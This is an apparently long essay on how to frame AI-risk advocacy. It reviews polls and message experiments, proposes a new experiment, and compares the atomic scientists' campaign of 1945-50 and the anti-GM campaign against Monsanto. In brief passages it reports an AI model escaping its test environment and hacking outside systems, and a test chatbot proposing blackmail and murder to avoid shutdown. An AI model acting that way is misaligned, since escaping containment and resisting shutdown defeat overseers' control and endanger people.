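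In the first round, the evidence offered for catastrophic risk was warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The argument is hard to combine with anger at Big Tech, because people would have to trust the heads of companies they distrust.

Between the rounds, the full story emerged of an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, and both conservatives and liberals became more willing to take catastrophic risk seriously. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The risk had sounded speculative in July, but now participants had a real example, as viewers of *The Day After* had Hiroshima.

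The comparison was not controlled, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it openly admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction. Its summary includes no participant numbers or scores. The finding is a good hypothesis for a larger experiment, and the first-round difference between conservatives and liberals is probably the part most worth testing.

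In the first round, participants backed the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules were:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

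This is encouraging for advocates, who apparently don't need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction before asking for a testing law. But the list includes something for nearly every camp, and nobody had to give anything up to support it. A person who cares only about data centers and a person who fears losing control of AI could both approve of the whole list, then disagree about a bill that contained one item from it.

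Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation," which they associated with bureaucracy, and worried more than liberals about China getting hold of chips. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. This is surprising, since most Republicans in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to act alone on AI rules. Perhaps an agreement that binds China appeals to people who dislike the vaguer idea of coordination, but comments from a few men in focus groups aren't enough to establish that.

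### A politician's speech about tech tycoons

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run from October 10 to November 4, 2024. To test whether messages work, which focus groups cannot show even when they suggest why, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none.

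The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going increasingly to "tech tycoons." It also promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two and also mentioned the tycoons. None mentioned extinction, catastrophe or China.

People then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

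| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Willing to sign, US only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | +2.4 |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true of the first two rows only. The optimistic statement mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition to protect workers, which is unsurprising because it said that workers would be fine. The balanced statement mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition in favor of AI. The pessimistic statement, the one most like a campaign against the industry, hardly changed willingness to sign, and the small rises in the last row could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives campaigners no reason to think that anger at tech tycoons drives people away, and little reason to think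 that it gets them to act.

A few groups responded more strongly to the pessimistic statement, which raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people who were not in work, education or training. These two groups probably overlap substantially, since many older people have retired. Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen groups, so one or two striking results could be due to chance.

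The effect on support for intervention was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase in mentions of job losses as a reason to intervene came mostly from people who had been optimistic about AI and jobs. This suggests that the message reached beyond people who already agreed with it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a wider coalition.

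People could also choose any of nine policies, two of which targeted technology companies: breaking up Big Tech monopolies and regulating AI and social media more strongly. Among people who said they had paid attention, the pessimistic statement raised support for these two policies by 2.5 points, the optimistic one, which criticized no one, by 2.4, and the balanced one by 4.8. Blaming tycoons made people want politicians to act but didn't give them a clearer idea of what to do, since it raised support for measures against Big Tech only about as much as praising AI did.

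People's stated intention to sign a petition is also a weak guide to whether they do. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one, but around 3% did so after reaching a link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. But in the British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation. Seismic's ranking depends entirely on what people said would make them act, so it may reflect intentions that most of them would not carry out.

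About two months after the experiment, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy preferences. Donald Trump had won the presidency and Germany's government had fallen in the meantime, but the effect of a single speech would probably have faded anyway. Campaigns repeat their messages for months, and no test described here measured the effect of that repetition.

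### Quotations, candidates and videos

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested real rhetoric on voters without telling them whose it was. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in six states, for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption.

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
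| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives enormously | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must help its companies win and cut red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

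Hawley's attack on a rich elite beat Sacks's call to help American companies win by nine points, so the anti-Big-Tech frame did better here than the nationalist one. Both lost clearly to the pope, who asked AI's builders to be good and blamed nobody. His request is hard to disagree with, and agreeing with it commits a company to very little. The quotations also differed in length, tone and subject, so the ranking can't show which part people liked. The test hid the speakers' names too, and a Democrat who agrees with an anonymous sentence may change her mind on learning that it came from Hawley.

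Toscano and Stone also asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent wanted them for a company whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, 70% for one whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% for one whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Forty-three percent wanted them for bad study help. In Seismic's contest, messages about children had easily beaten messages about extinction. But when Toscano and Stone described a specific disaster and a company responsible for it, voters were about as likely to want penalties for large public harms as for the death of a child. That suggests liability could join the two concerns, though people who want to punish a company after a disaster may not want its models tested beforehand.

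In a separate experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with a single position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, or to speed up permits for power plants for data centers, gained much less and sometimes lost support. Respondents were guessing how they would vote, and the experiment included no candidate who warned of catastrophe.

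*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) compared the two frames more directly. In March 2026 the firm asked 6,594 people which should matter more to the government. Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits, and 20% chose giving companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Trump voters preferred help for workers by 50% to 24%. The wording favors the first option, because its stated downside is limited profits for tech companies, while the second option's is lost American jobs. A question that set help for workers against losing a military lead to China might have produced a different result.

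Blue Rose also tested more than 1,000 social media videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that attacked the power and profits behind AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example script promises people who lose their jobs to AI a new job, income protection up to $250,000, healthcare and housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Nothing in the plan would require a company to test a model or be able to shut it down. The video is effective, but the law it promotes is a jobs guarantee, so a safety advocate who joined this campaign would risk from the start that the guarantee would replace safety rules. Because the videos raise support for Democrats, Republicans could also reasonably conclude that the message exists to help Democrats win.

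Yet in January 2026 the same firm found that 69% of people said AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17% said it would be mostly beneficial. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other in the previous year. This roughly fits Seismic's description of people who agree with the warning when they hear it and then think about something else.

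The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by the YouTube creator Drew Spartz about a test in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to escape shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," a detail from further inside the research paper, and it then drew 10 million views. Views measure curiosity rather than support for a law, but a danger that scores badly when described abstractly can evidently attract a large audience as a story about one machine.

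### The missing experiment

None of these studies combined a warning about catastrophe with the frames advocates attach to it and then made people choose between laws. Seismic and Blue Rose did not measure which safety rules their messages would build support for. Battiston and colleagues presented policies but no warning of catastrophe, and Engagious presented a package without making people choose among its parts.

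An experiment with eight groups could fill the gap. Four groups would read a short passage about catastrophic risk, and four would read a neutral passage. Within each set of four, one group would read nothing more, and the other three would each read a different argument, about the race with China, the power of technology companies, or jobs and children. Researchers would attribute every text to the same unnamed speaker and keep the lengths equal, so that the groups differed only in the content of what they read. Given Engagious's findings, the passage on catastrophe should probably describe a real incident and leave out the executives.

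Before reading anything, participants would answer questions about their existing views. Four questions that Lundgren and Tallberg used would serve well: whether AI is more of an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Researchers could then tell whether a frame had persuaded people who were not already worried, and whether the China argument worked only on people who already disliked international cooperation.

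Afterwards, participants would rank AI among other issues, as a measure of salience. They would then choose the one law they most wanted Congress to pass from a list in random order:

- a requirement that developers test their most powerful models and be able to shut them down
- tighter limits on selling chips to China
- the break-up of the largest technology companies
- a temporary ban on new data centers
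- fewer rules, so that American companies can move faster
- no new law

Each option would come with its main drawback. The set of options affects people's answers, as the AI Policy Institute's questions about data centers showed. Offering every law at once would show what people want when they can't have everything. A real petition for each law, linked directly after the choice, would test whether people meant what they chose. At the signing rate that Battiston and colleagues saw, a group of 1,000 would produce only about 30 signatures, so researchers would also need to count clicks.

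Suppose that 30% of people who read neither a warning about catastrophe nor an argument about company power choose the testing law. The share is 34% among those who read only the warning, 28% among those who read only the argument, and 40% among those who read both. The warning adds 4 points on its own and 12 points when added to the argument, so the argument makes the warning 8 points more effective. Suppose instead that only 28% of those who read both choose the testing law, while support for breaking up the companies rises by 10 points. The combined message has then won support for a different law, even if more people say that Congress must act.

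Measuring an 8-point difference of this kind takes a large sample because it depends on four groups, each of which adds its own error. With 200 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 14 points to stand out from chance, and with 1,000 it would have to be about 6. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments with eight conditions. At the same price per person, 8,000 people, or 1,000 per condition, would cost about $66,000, and a second survey two months later would cost somewhat more. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would require a still larger sample. But without that comparison, a combined message that raised support for testing among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans could look like a success overall and still make a bipartisan bill harder to pass.

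## The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1950

No one has tested this with AI, but the atomic scientists' campaign is a rough precedent. After the Second World War, scientists who had built the atomic bomb warned the public how terrible the next war would be and called for civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control abroad. They won civilian control, with conditions many of them disliked. The effort for international control failed, and by 1950 much of the public they had warned supported building the hydrogen bomb.

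### From the laboratories to Washington

Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the bomb, had worried about its political consequences before anyone used it. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, they formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. These groups kept quiet in public for two months at the War Department's request. On October 3 the department released the May-Johnson bill, which stressed military uses of atomic energy and would have extended wartime secrecy into peacetime. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004) recounts how the bill gave the groups a cause. By October 31, people from every major laboratory in the project had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and opened its membership to the whole profession.

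Most members were young. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older. Senior figures such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, stayed out of the movement. Drueding points out that they already had influence in government as advisers.

The scientists made three main points, according to *A peril and a hope*, Smith's (1965) history of the movement: the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defense against it existed, and a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilization. They put this case to a wide audience in *One World or None*, a 1946 paperback edited by Masters and Way that cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies (Federation of American Scientists, 2007). Nobel laureates wrote about half of the essays, and Inkstick describes the remedy they urged as world government.

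### Fear as a method

The campaigners deliberately used fear. Boyer (1998) gives many examples in *Fallout*, a collection that restates the argument of his 1985 book *By the Bomb's Early Light*. The office manager of the Chicago group advised one of its speakers to "scare them a little." The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio program described an atomic attack on the city and troops sealing off the ruins with the dead still inside. A 1947 article in Reader's Digest put the number of New Yorkers dead or missing after a single explosion at 389,101.

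These speeches and articles nearly always ended with an appeal for international control. The campaigners expected people who understood the danger to demand the abolition of atomic weapons, and they thought the stakes justified frightening the public.

Some allies doubted the campaign's use of fear. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who wrote the foreword to *One World or None*, wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that fear "can never be depended upon to produce good." His job also gave him a reason to prefer a hopeful message, since it included promoting the peaceful uses of the atom.

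### Civilian control, with secrecy

By December 1945 the scientists and their allies had effectively stopped the May-Johnson bill, and Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. The Senate passed McMahon's bill by unanimous consent in June 1946, the House passed it in July by 265 votes to 79, and President Harry Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1. Under the act, a commission of five civilians took over the Army's bomb plants and laboratories at the start of 1947.

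In February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, a newspaper columnist revealed that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada, and legislators began to see ordinary correspondence between scientists as a security risk. Drueding writes that they tightened the bill in response, and that scientists who criticized it were accused of being potential spies. The final act created a legal category, "restricted data," that covered almost everything about making bombs and the material for them, whoever had discovered it. Passing such data to someone else with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The act also created a formal committee of military officers to advise the commission.

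In one way, the secrecy rules worked against the scientists' wish to keep the bomb from spreading. Britain had helped build it but lost access to American work, and in January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make its own.

The campaign probably changed this law. The scientists organized in response to a particular bill, the bill died within months, and its successor contained their main demand. It is less clear that fear of atomic war was the reason. Many legislators disliked the idea of generals running a new industry in peacetime, and Truman himself came to favor civilian control. The scientists also wanted the Army out of their own laboratories, which made them partly bootleggers as well as Baptists in Yandle's terms.

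The act did not restrain the arsenal either. The civilian commission mainly made bombs, and Boyer says the law created only the "appearance" of civilian control. The law included both a nationalist demand for secrecy and the scientists' demand for civilian managers, and both sides could call it a victory.

### The Baruch Plan

The international campaign began with a plan the scientists liked, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. A board of consultants that included Lilienthal and Oppenheimer wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The report rejected a system that relied on inspection alone, because it would need a very large number of inspectors and the work of auditing and policing would not attract scientists capable of catching a cheat. The board proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run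 the dangerous plants itself, leaving the safer uses to individual countries. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant openly, which would give the others time to respond.

Truman handed the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Boyer describes as an anti-Communist hard-liner. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan kept the international authority, but countries that broke the rules would face swift penalties that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

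The Soviet Union's first objection to the Baruch Plan was that it would have to open its territory at the start, in return for what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, calls "a pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed starting with a treaty that would ban the bomb and require existing stocks to be destroyed within three months, with the details of control to follow. The Soviet government also wanted to keep its veto, since the United States could count on most of the votes at the United Nations. Stalin also had his own bomb program, which he would have to give up under the plan while American scientists kept everything they knew.

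American conduct did not help the talks. In July, soon after they began, the Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll. At the end of the year the UN commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The talks continued until 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

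Baruch may not have expected an agreement. In *The Politics of Failure*, a study of arms control and public opinion, Graham (1989) quotes an entry from Lilienthal's diary in which Oppenheimer reports that Baruch's team had no hope of one and talked about "preparing the American people for a refusal by Russia." When a colleague suggested bringing matters to a head, Baruch replied that they had to continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have." Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that some of the support may be weak or cynical.

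A more generous offer might also have failed. Stalin might have refused any plan that let foreigners run plants on Soviet soil, and the Acheson-Lilienthal version required that too.

### Boyer's argument

Boyer thinks the scientists' campaign backfired. In his account, the scientists taught Americans to fear the bomb, and once the Cold War set in, most Americans concluded that they would be safest with more and bigger bombs than anyone else. In a passage of *By the Bomb's Early Light* quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he writes that by 1950 the early horror had given way to "uneasy acquiescence in the goal of maintaining atomic superiority over the Russians." When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

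Boyer's best evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign and edited its journal, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In January 1951 Rabinowitch wrote that the scientists had left the public "half-educated," because people had learned how powerful the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it. His regret deserves weight because he took part in the campaign, but he was judging the effect of his own speeches and had no measurement of it.

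Boyer also uses polls from the Korean War. In August 1950, 28% of Americans favored using the atomic bomb there, and by late 1951, he reports, slightly more than half supported dropping it on "military targets." Gallup's own figures are weaker evidence that support grew. In the first poll, 60% were opposed. In the second, 40% were in favor and another 10% gave qualified support, but Gallup had changed the question to ask about United Nations forces and mention military targets. When Gallup asked people in their own words what the United States should do next in Korea, only 9% mentioned the bomb. Support may have grown, but these two polls can't show by how much.

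### How frightened the public was

Boyer's argument requires that the campaign frightened a large part of the public. A national survey in the summer of 1946, when the campaign was at its height, gives reason to doubt that it did. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb and that very few belittled its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most of the unworried accepted that the bomb was dangerous but said that worrying was pointless, that they were busy, or that the problem was the government's responsibility. Eighty years later, Blue Rose Research found that most people expected harm from superintelligence but ranked AI low among their concerns.

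Eberhart's results also show that most people accepted the first of the scientists' three points, that other countries would soon be able to make the bomb. Only 2% thought other countries could never make it, and 5% thought it would take them ten years or "a long time." Only a quarter accepted the second point, that there was no defense, while more than a third expected American scientists to invent one before any other country had the bomb.

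A vivid account of the third point, about where an arms race would lead, could unintentionally reassure people, because many reasoned that a weapon this terrible would stop governments from starting wars.

Among people who knew what the United Nations was, an overwhelming majority opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most took the proposal to mean handing a secret to foreigners, even though many of them had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb.

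Graham, who compiled 131 poll questions from 1945 to 1950, found the same resistance to sharing the "secret," but also lasting support for international control when questions described it differently. From 1947 to 1949, a small majority was willing to put American atomic factories under an international agency. After the Soviet test of 1949, between 60% and 69% wanted negotiations, more than before the test, though support fell back to between 50% and 59% within eight months. The public evidently wanted both negotiations and atomic bombs, much as the Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 could favor both outspending China and cooperating with it.

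Public opinion did move as Boyer describes on one question, international control. In early 1946 a majority supported it even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. That majority later disappeared, a change Graham finds in polls from June and August 1946. People also became more willing to rely on atomic weapons for the country's security.

Graham partly blames how the scientists communicated. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan, but many of the campaign's leaders had opposed it and did not hide this. Opponents of international control studied the polls and framed the debate accordingly, while its supporters made little effort to learn why people disagreed.

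### The Soviet explanation

An alternative to Boyer's account is that the Soviet Union would have brought about an arms race whatever American scientists said. Opinion turned against giving up the bomb during the same months as the Canadian spy case, a crisis over Soviet troops in Iran, and Winston Churchill's speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists the events that made the Communist countries look to the West like a single aggressive alliance, including the coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and Mao's victory in China in 1949. Boyer concedes that Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria helped to end the scientists' influence.

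The Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb in any case. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* notes that most experts had expected one within four or five years, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had guessed about twenty. Spies sped up the work, perhaps by two years, according to estimates in a Federation of American Scientists newsletter. A first Soviet test in 1951 rather than 1949 would probably have set off the same competition.

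The timing of the hydrogen bomb decision also counts against Boyer. Truman decided after four months of mostly secret debate among officials and a few scientists, and against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. The public approved afterwards, but it could not have demanded a program that hardly anyone knew was under discussion.

Public fear may have mattered indirectly. According to Graham, officials assumed that Americans would react to the Soviet test with hysteria, and this was a major reason they decided to enlarge the stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. The polls showed no hysteria. If Graham is right, the campaign may have had its largest effect on officials, who had heard so often that the public was terrified that they believed it. But he doesn't show that they got the idea from the scientists.

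Soviet conduct explains most of the arms race, since it gave the United States a reason to build up and the Soviet Union would have built bombs regardless. The scientists' campaign may have made it easier to win support for the buildup, but a milder campaign would probably have led to much the same outcome.

By 1950 financial and political trouble had largely closed the movement down, though the Federation and the Bulletin survived. The scientists had asked for cooperation with the Soviet Union, and once it was the enemy, their opponents could treat the request as evidence of disloyalty. In 1946 one of the movement's organizations fired its director, Daniel Melcher, and Drueding concludes from FBI files that the real purpose was to remove any possible Communist influence. Congressional investigators pursued the physicist Edward Condon for years without establishing that he had done anything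 wrong.

### A warning and its remedy

The scientists named a remedy at the end of nearly every speech, but their warning made sense without it, and people could accept the warning and choose a different remedy. Benford and Snow's point about causes applies here. The scientists blamed the weapon itself, but a listener who already distrusted the Soviet Union could easily blame the Soviet Union instead. More American bombs then looked like a sensible precaution, and the campaign's own evidence about the bomb's power supported that view.

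In the United States, the scientists had one bill to defeat and another to pass, and frightened citizens could write to the members of Congress who would vote on both. The scientists' demand survived, though Congress added secrecy rules. Their international plan depended on a foreign government that American voters could not influence, as an AI treaty with China would. When Moscow refused, the scientists had no proposal that Washington could carry out alone, while the people who wanted more bombs had one.

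## The campaign against genetically modified crops and Monsanto

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, blamed companies, above all Monsanto, the American firm that led the market for engineered seed. The atomic scientists, by contrast, had blamed a weapon and let their audience decide who was dangerous. The campaign against GM crops won strict rules in Europe and a weak labeling law in the United States, but it did not reduce the companies' control over seeds in either place.

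### How the grievances came together

Scientists were the first to raise the question of whether altering DNA was safe. In 1975 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors at Asilomar, California. According to the Sentience Institute, they drew up voluntary guidelines for laboratories working with altered DNA. The guidelines influenced researchers, but the conference did not start a popular movement.

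*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement against genetically modified crops to a small group of Americans who had campaigned against the Vietnam War, nuclear power or pesticides. Cary Fowler had studied how new crop varieties and chemicals affected small farmers in poor countries. Jack Doyle, an environmental advocate who worked on energy, tracked oil companies such as Royal Dutch Shell as they moved into the seed business. Biologists in the Council for Responsible Genetics worried about health and about altered organisms escaping.

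Patent law gave these people a common opponent. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered microbes, and in 1985 a patent board allowed patents on plants too. A company could now own the genes in a seed and forbid farmers to replant it. Schurman and Munro found that moral outrage held the activists together even though they were outraged by different things, from corporate greed to "playing god" with nature.

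Benford and Snow would call this bridging, but Schurman and Munro doubt that the activists chose their message to recruit people. The activists had worked out their criticism of corporate power long before they had much of an audience. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence about AI safety advocates who take up anger at Big Tech because it polls well.

For twenty years the group had a tiny following and no powerful allies. In 1996, Monsanto's engineered soybeans began arriving in Europe, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones. Greenpeace assigned 15 full-time campaigners to the issue and blockaded the ports. It objected that the risk was untested, that shoppers had no choice, and that the company had not asked anyone's permission. The industry also promised too much, which Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, a post about their book *Fighting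 for the Future of Food*, call a political mistake that gave activists "room to maneuver."

### The terminator seed

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to make crops whose seeds would not grow. The company would treat seeds with a chemical before selling them. The plants would grow normally, but the chemical would switch on a gene that made a toxin in their seeds and stopped them from germinating. Farmers who usually saved part of the harvest for planting would have to buy new seed every year. Campaigners named the method "Terminator." That spring Monsanto announced that it intended to merge with Delta and Pine Land.

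The patent on sterile seeds gave several parts of the coalition a reason to object. Hunger campaigners saw a threat to poor farmers, critics of patents objected to a company using the plant's own biology to enforce its ownership, and environmentalists feared that sterility would spread to other crops. Siepel (2004), in a student thesis on the dispute, notes that the technology was also meant to keep engineered genes from spreading to other plants, a spread that ecologists in the movement feared. Critics answered that the treatment would fail in some seeds. In any case, the coalition put farmers' freedom to save seed ahead of this possible safeguard.

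In India, the campaign joined nationalism to anger at a foreign company. On November 29, 1998, members of a farmers' union in Karnataka set fire to a Monsanto trial of Bt cotton, which makes its own insecticide against bollworms. Two days later, farmers in Andhra Pradesh uprooted and burned another. The protesters believed the trials were a cover for introducing the terminator gene, according to Down To Earth's *Monsanto's experiments on "Bollard" cotton come underfire in Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh*. The cotton did not contain the gene, which India's government had already banned, but Andhra Pradesh still stopped all of Monsanto's field tests. Ronald Herring, a political scientist who favors Bt cotton, wrote in a column for CASI, an Indian studies center at the University of Pennsylvania, that the false story strengthened nationalist criticism of multinational companies.

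Monsanto gave way in October 1999, when its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in a public letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation not to sell sterile seeds (*Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, 1999). *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, by the consultant Gerald Graham, attributes the decision mainly to a rebuke from the foundation's president, at a time when the company's image and share price were suffering. Monsanto gave up little, since it did not yet own the technology, which Shapiro described as at least five years from the market. He also declined to rule out methods that would switch off only the engineered trait in saved seed. Campaigners at ETC Group warned in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) that the company was still working on "other Traitor Technologies."

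In 2000 the member countries of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against testing or selling sterile seeds, and no company has sold them since. The campaign had stopped them, but patent law already barred farmers from replanting Monsanto's patented varieties. The company sued farmers who did, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Monsanto against an Indiana soybean farmer.

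### Europe's moratorium and America's labels

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. People call this a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and on tracing GM ingredients through the supply chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004. Since 2015 EU law has let each member country ban farmers from growing GM crops, and more than half have done so.

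In the United States, the campaigners concentrated on labels. California's Proposition 37 would have required labels on most food made from GM crops. Voters rejected it in November 2012 by 51.4% to 48.6%. Opponents spent about $46 million, including about $8 million from Monsanto, while supporters spent about $9 million. Support fell from around 60% in a September poll to 44% by late October, as the opponents' advertising warned of higher grocery bills. The money probably mattered, though support for ballot measures often falls once voters hear about costs. Anger at a company as rich as Monsanto can unite a coalition, but the company can also outspend that coalition.

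*Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* (Pechlaner, 2023) describes a movement that reinvented itself after each setback. In 2014 Vermont passed a labeling law, which took effect on July 1, 2016. Within weeks Congress overrode it with a national disclosure law, which passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117. The national law let companies comply with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

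The law gave food manufacturers the single national rule they wanted. It also let certified organic producers advertise their food as free of GM ingredients, and the main organic trade association supported it while other labeling campaigners fought it. Organic companies had helped pay for the campaign for Proposition 37, which would have exempted certified organic food from its labeling requirement. Yandle's model predicts that commercial allies will attend to the details of a law, and the organic companies behaved much as it predicts.

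| What campaigners wanted | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review of every crop | Compulsory, after a halt in approvals from 1998 to 2004 | Reviews under older laws, with voluntary consultation on food safety |
| Labels | Compulsory on most GM food since 2004 | Compulsory disclosure since 2022, with a scannable code as one option |
| No patents on living things | A 1998 directive allows patents on engineered plants | Patents on engineered organisms since 1980 |
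| Less concentration among seed companies | Regulators let Bayer, a German company, buy Monsanto in 2018 | Regulators let the same purchase go ahead |

In Europe, then, the alliance produced a real safety measure in the sense of a duty on developers. The anti-corporate demands fared badly everywhere.

### What the corporate target added

The evidence that anger at companies brought in organizations is stronger than the evidence that it brought in the public. Schurman and Munro (2006) count three American groups with staff working on agricultural biotechnology in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and nearly 30 from the 1990s on. Family-farm groups and the United Methodist Church joined one of the main networks. Safety science alone would have been unlikely to attract them, because no GM crop had caused a disaster comparable to Chernobyl and GM soybeans looked like any others.

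Yet the movement gained a broad popular base in Europe, where political and economic complaints mattered less to the early critics than they did in the United States. European campaigners emphasized risk and consumer rights to a public that had just lived through food scares, including "mad cow" disease, which had passed from cattle to humans. Schurman and Munro also suggest that the professional character of the American groups may have kept them from recruiting more widely. Hostility to corporations seems to have kept a small core of activists working through two decades of failure, but fear about food brought crowds out to protest.

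Some of the difference had little to do with framing. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods,"* argues that the industry's structure was a primary reason the movement succeeded in Western Europe. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compare Britain with the United States and also point to the chain of companies between seed producers and shoppers. Britain's large supermarkets sold much of their food under their own names, so they had reason to drop genetically modified ingredients that frightened customers, and by 1999 they were doing so.

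The pressure then spread across the Atlantic without any law. According to Messer's review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Monsanto abandoned GM potatoes and wheat because food processors, retailers and eventually farmers feared losing customers. In India, by contrast, farmers disagreed with the activists who claimed to speak for them. The government approved Bt cotton in March 2002, a day after a farmers' rally demanded it, and farmers adopted it quickly.

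### The science settled faster than the politics

In 1999 a Cornell University study appeared to show that pollen from engineered corn could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, and protesters from Seattle to Sydney began wearing butterfly wings. Field studies published two years later found the danger to monarchs negligible. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though it did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem on farms. A Pew survey published in 2015 found that 88% of scientists in a large American scientific association thought GM foods safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public.

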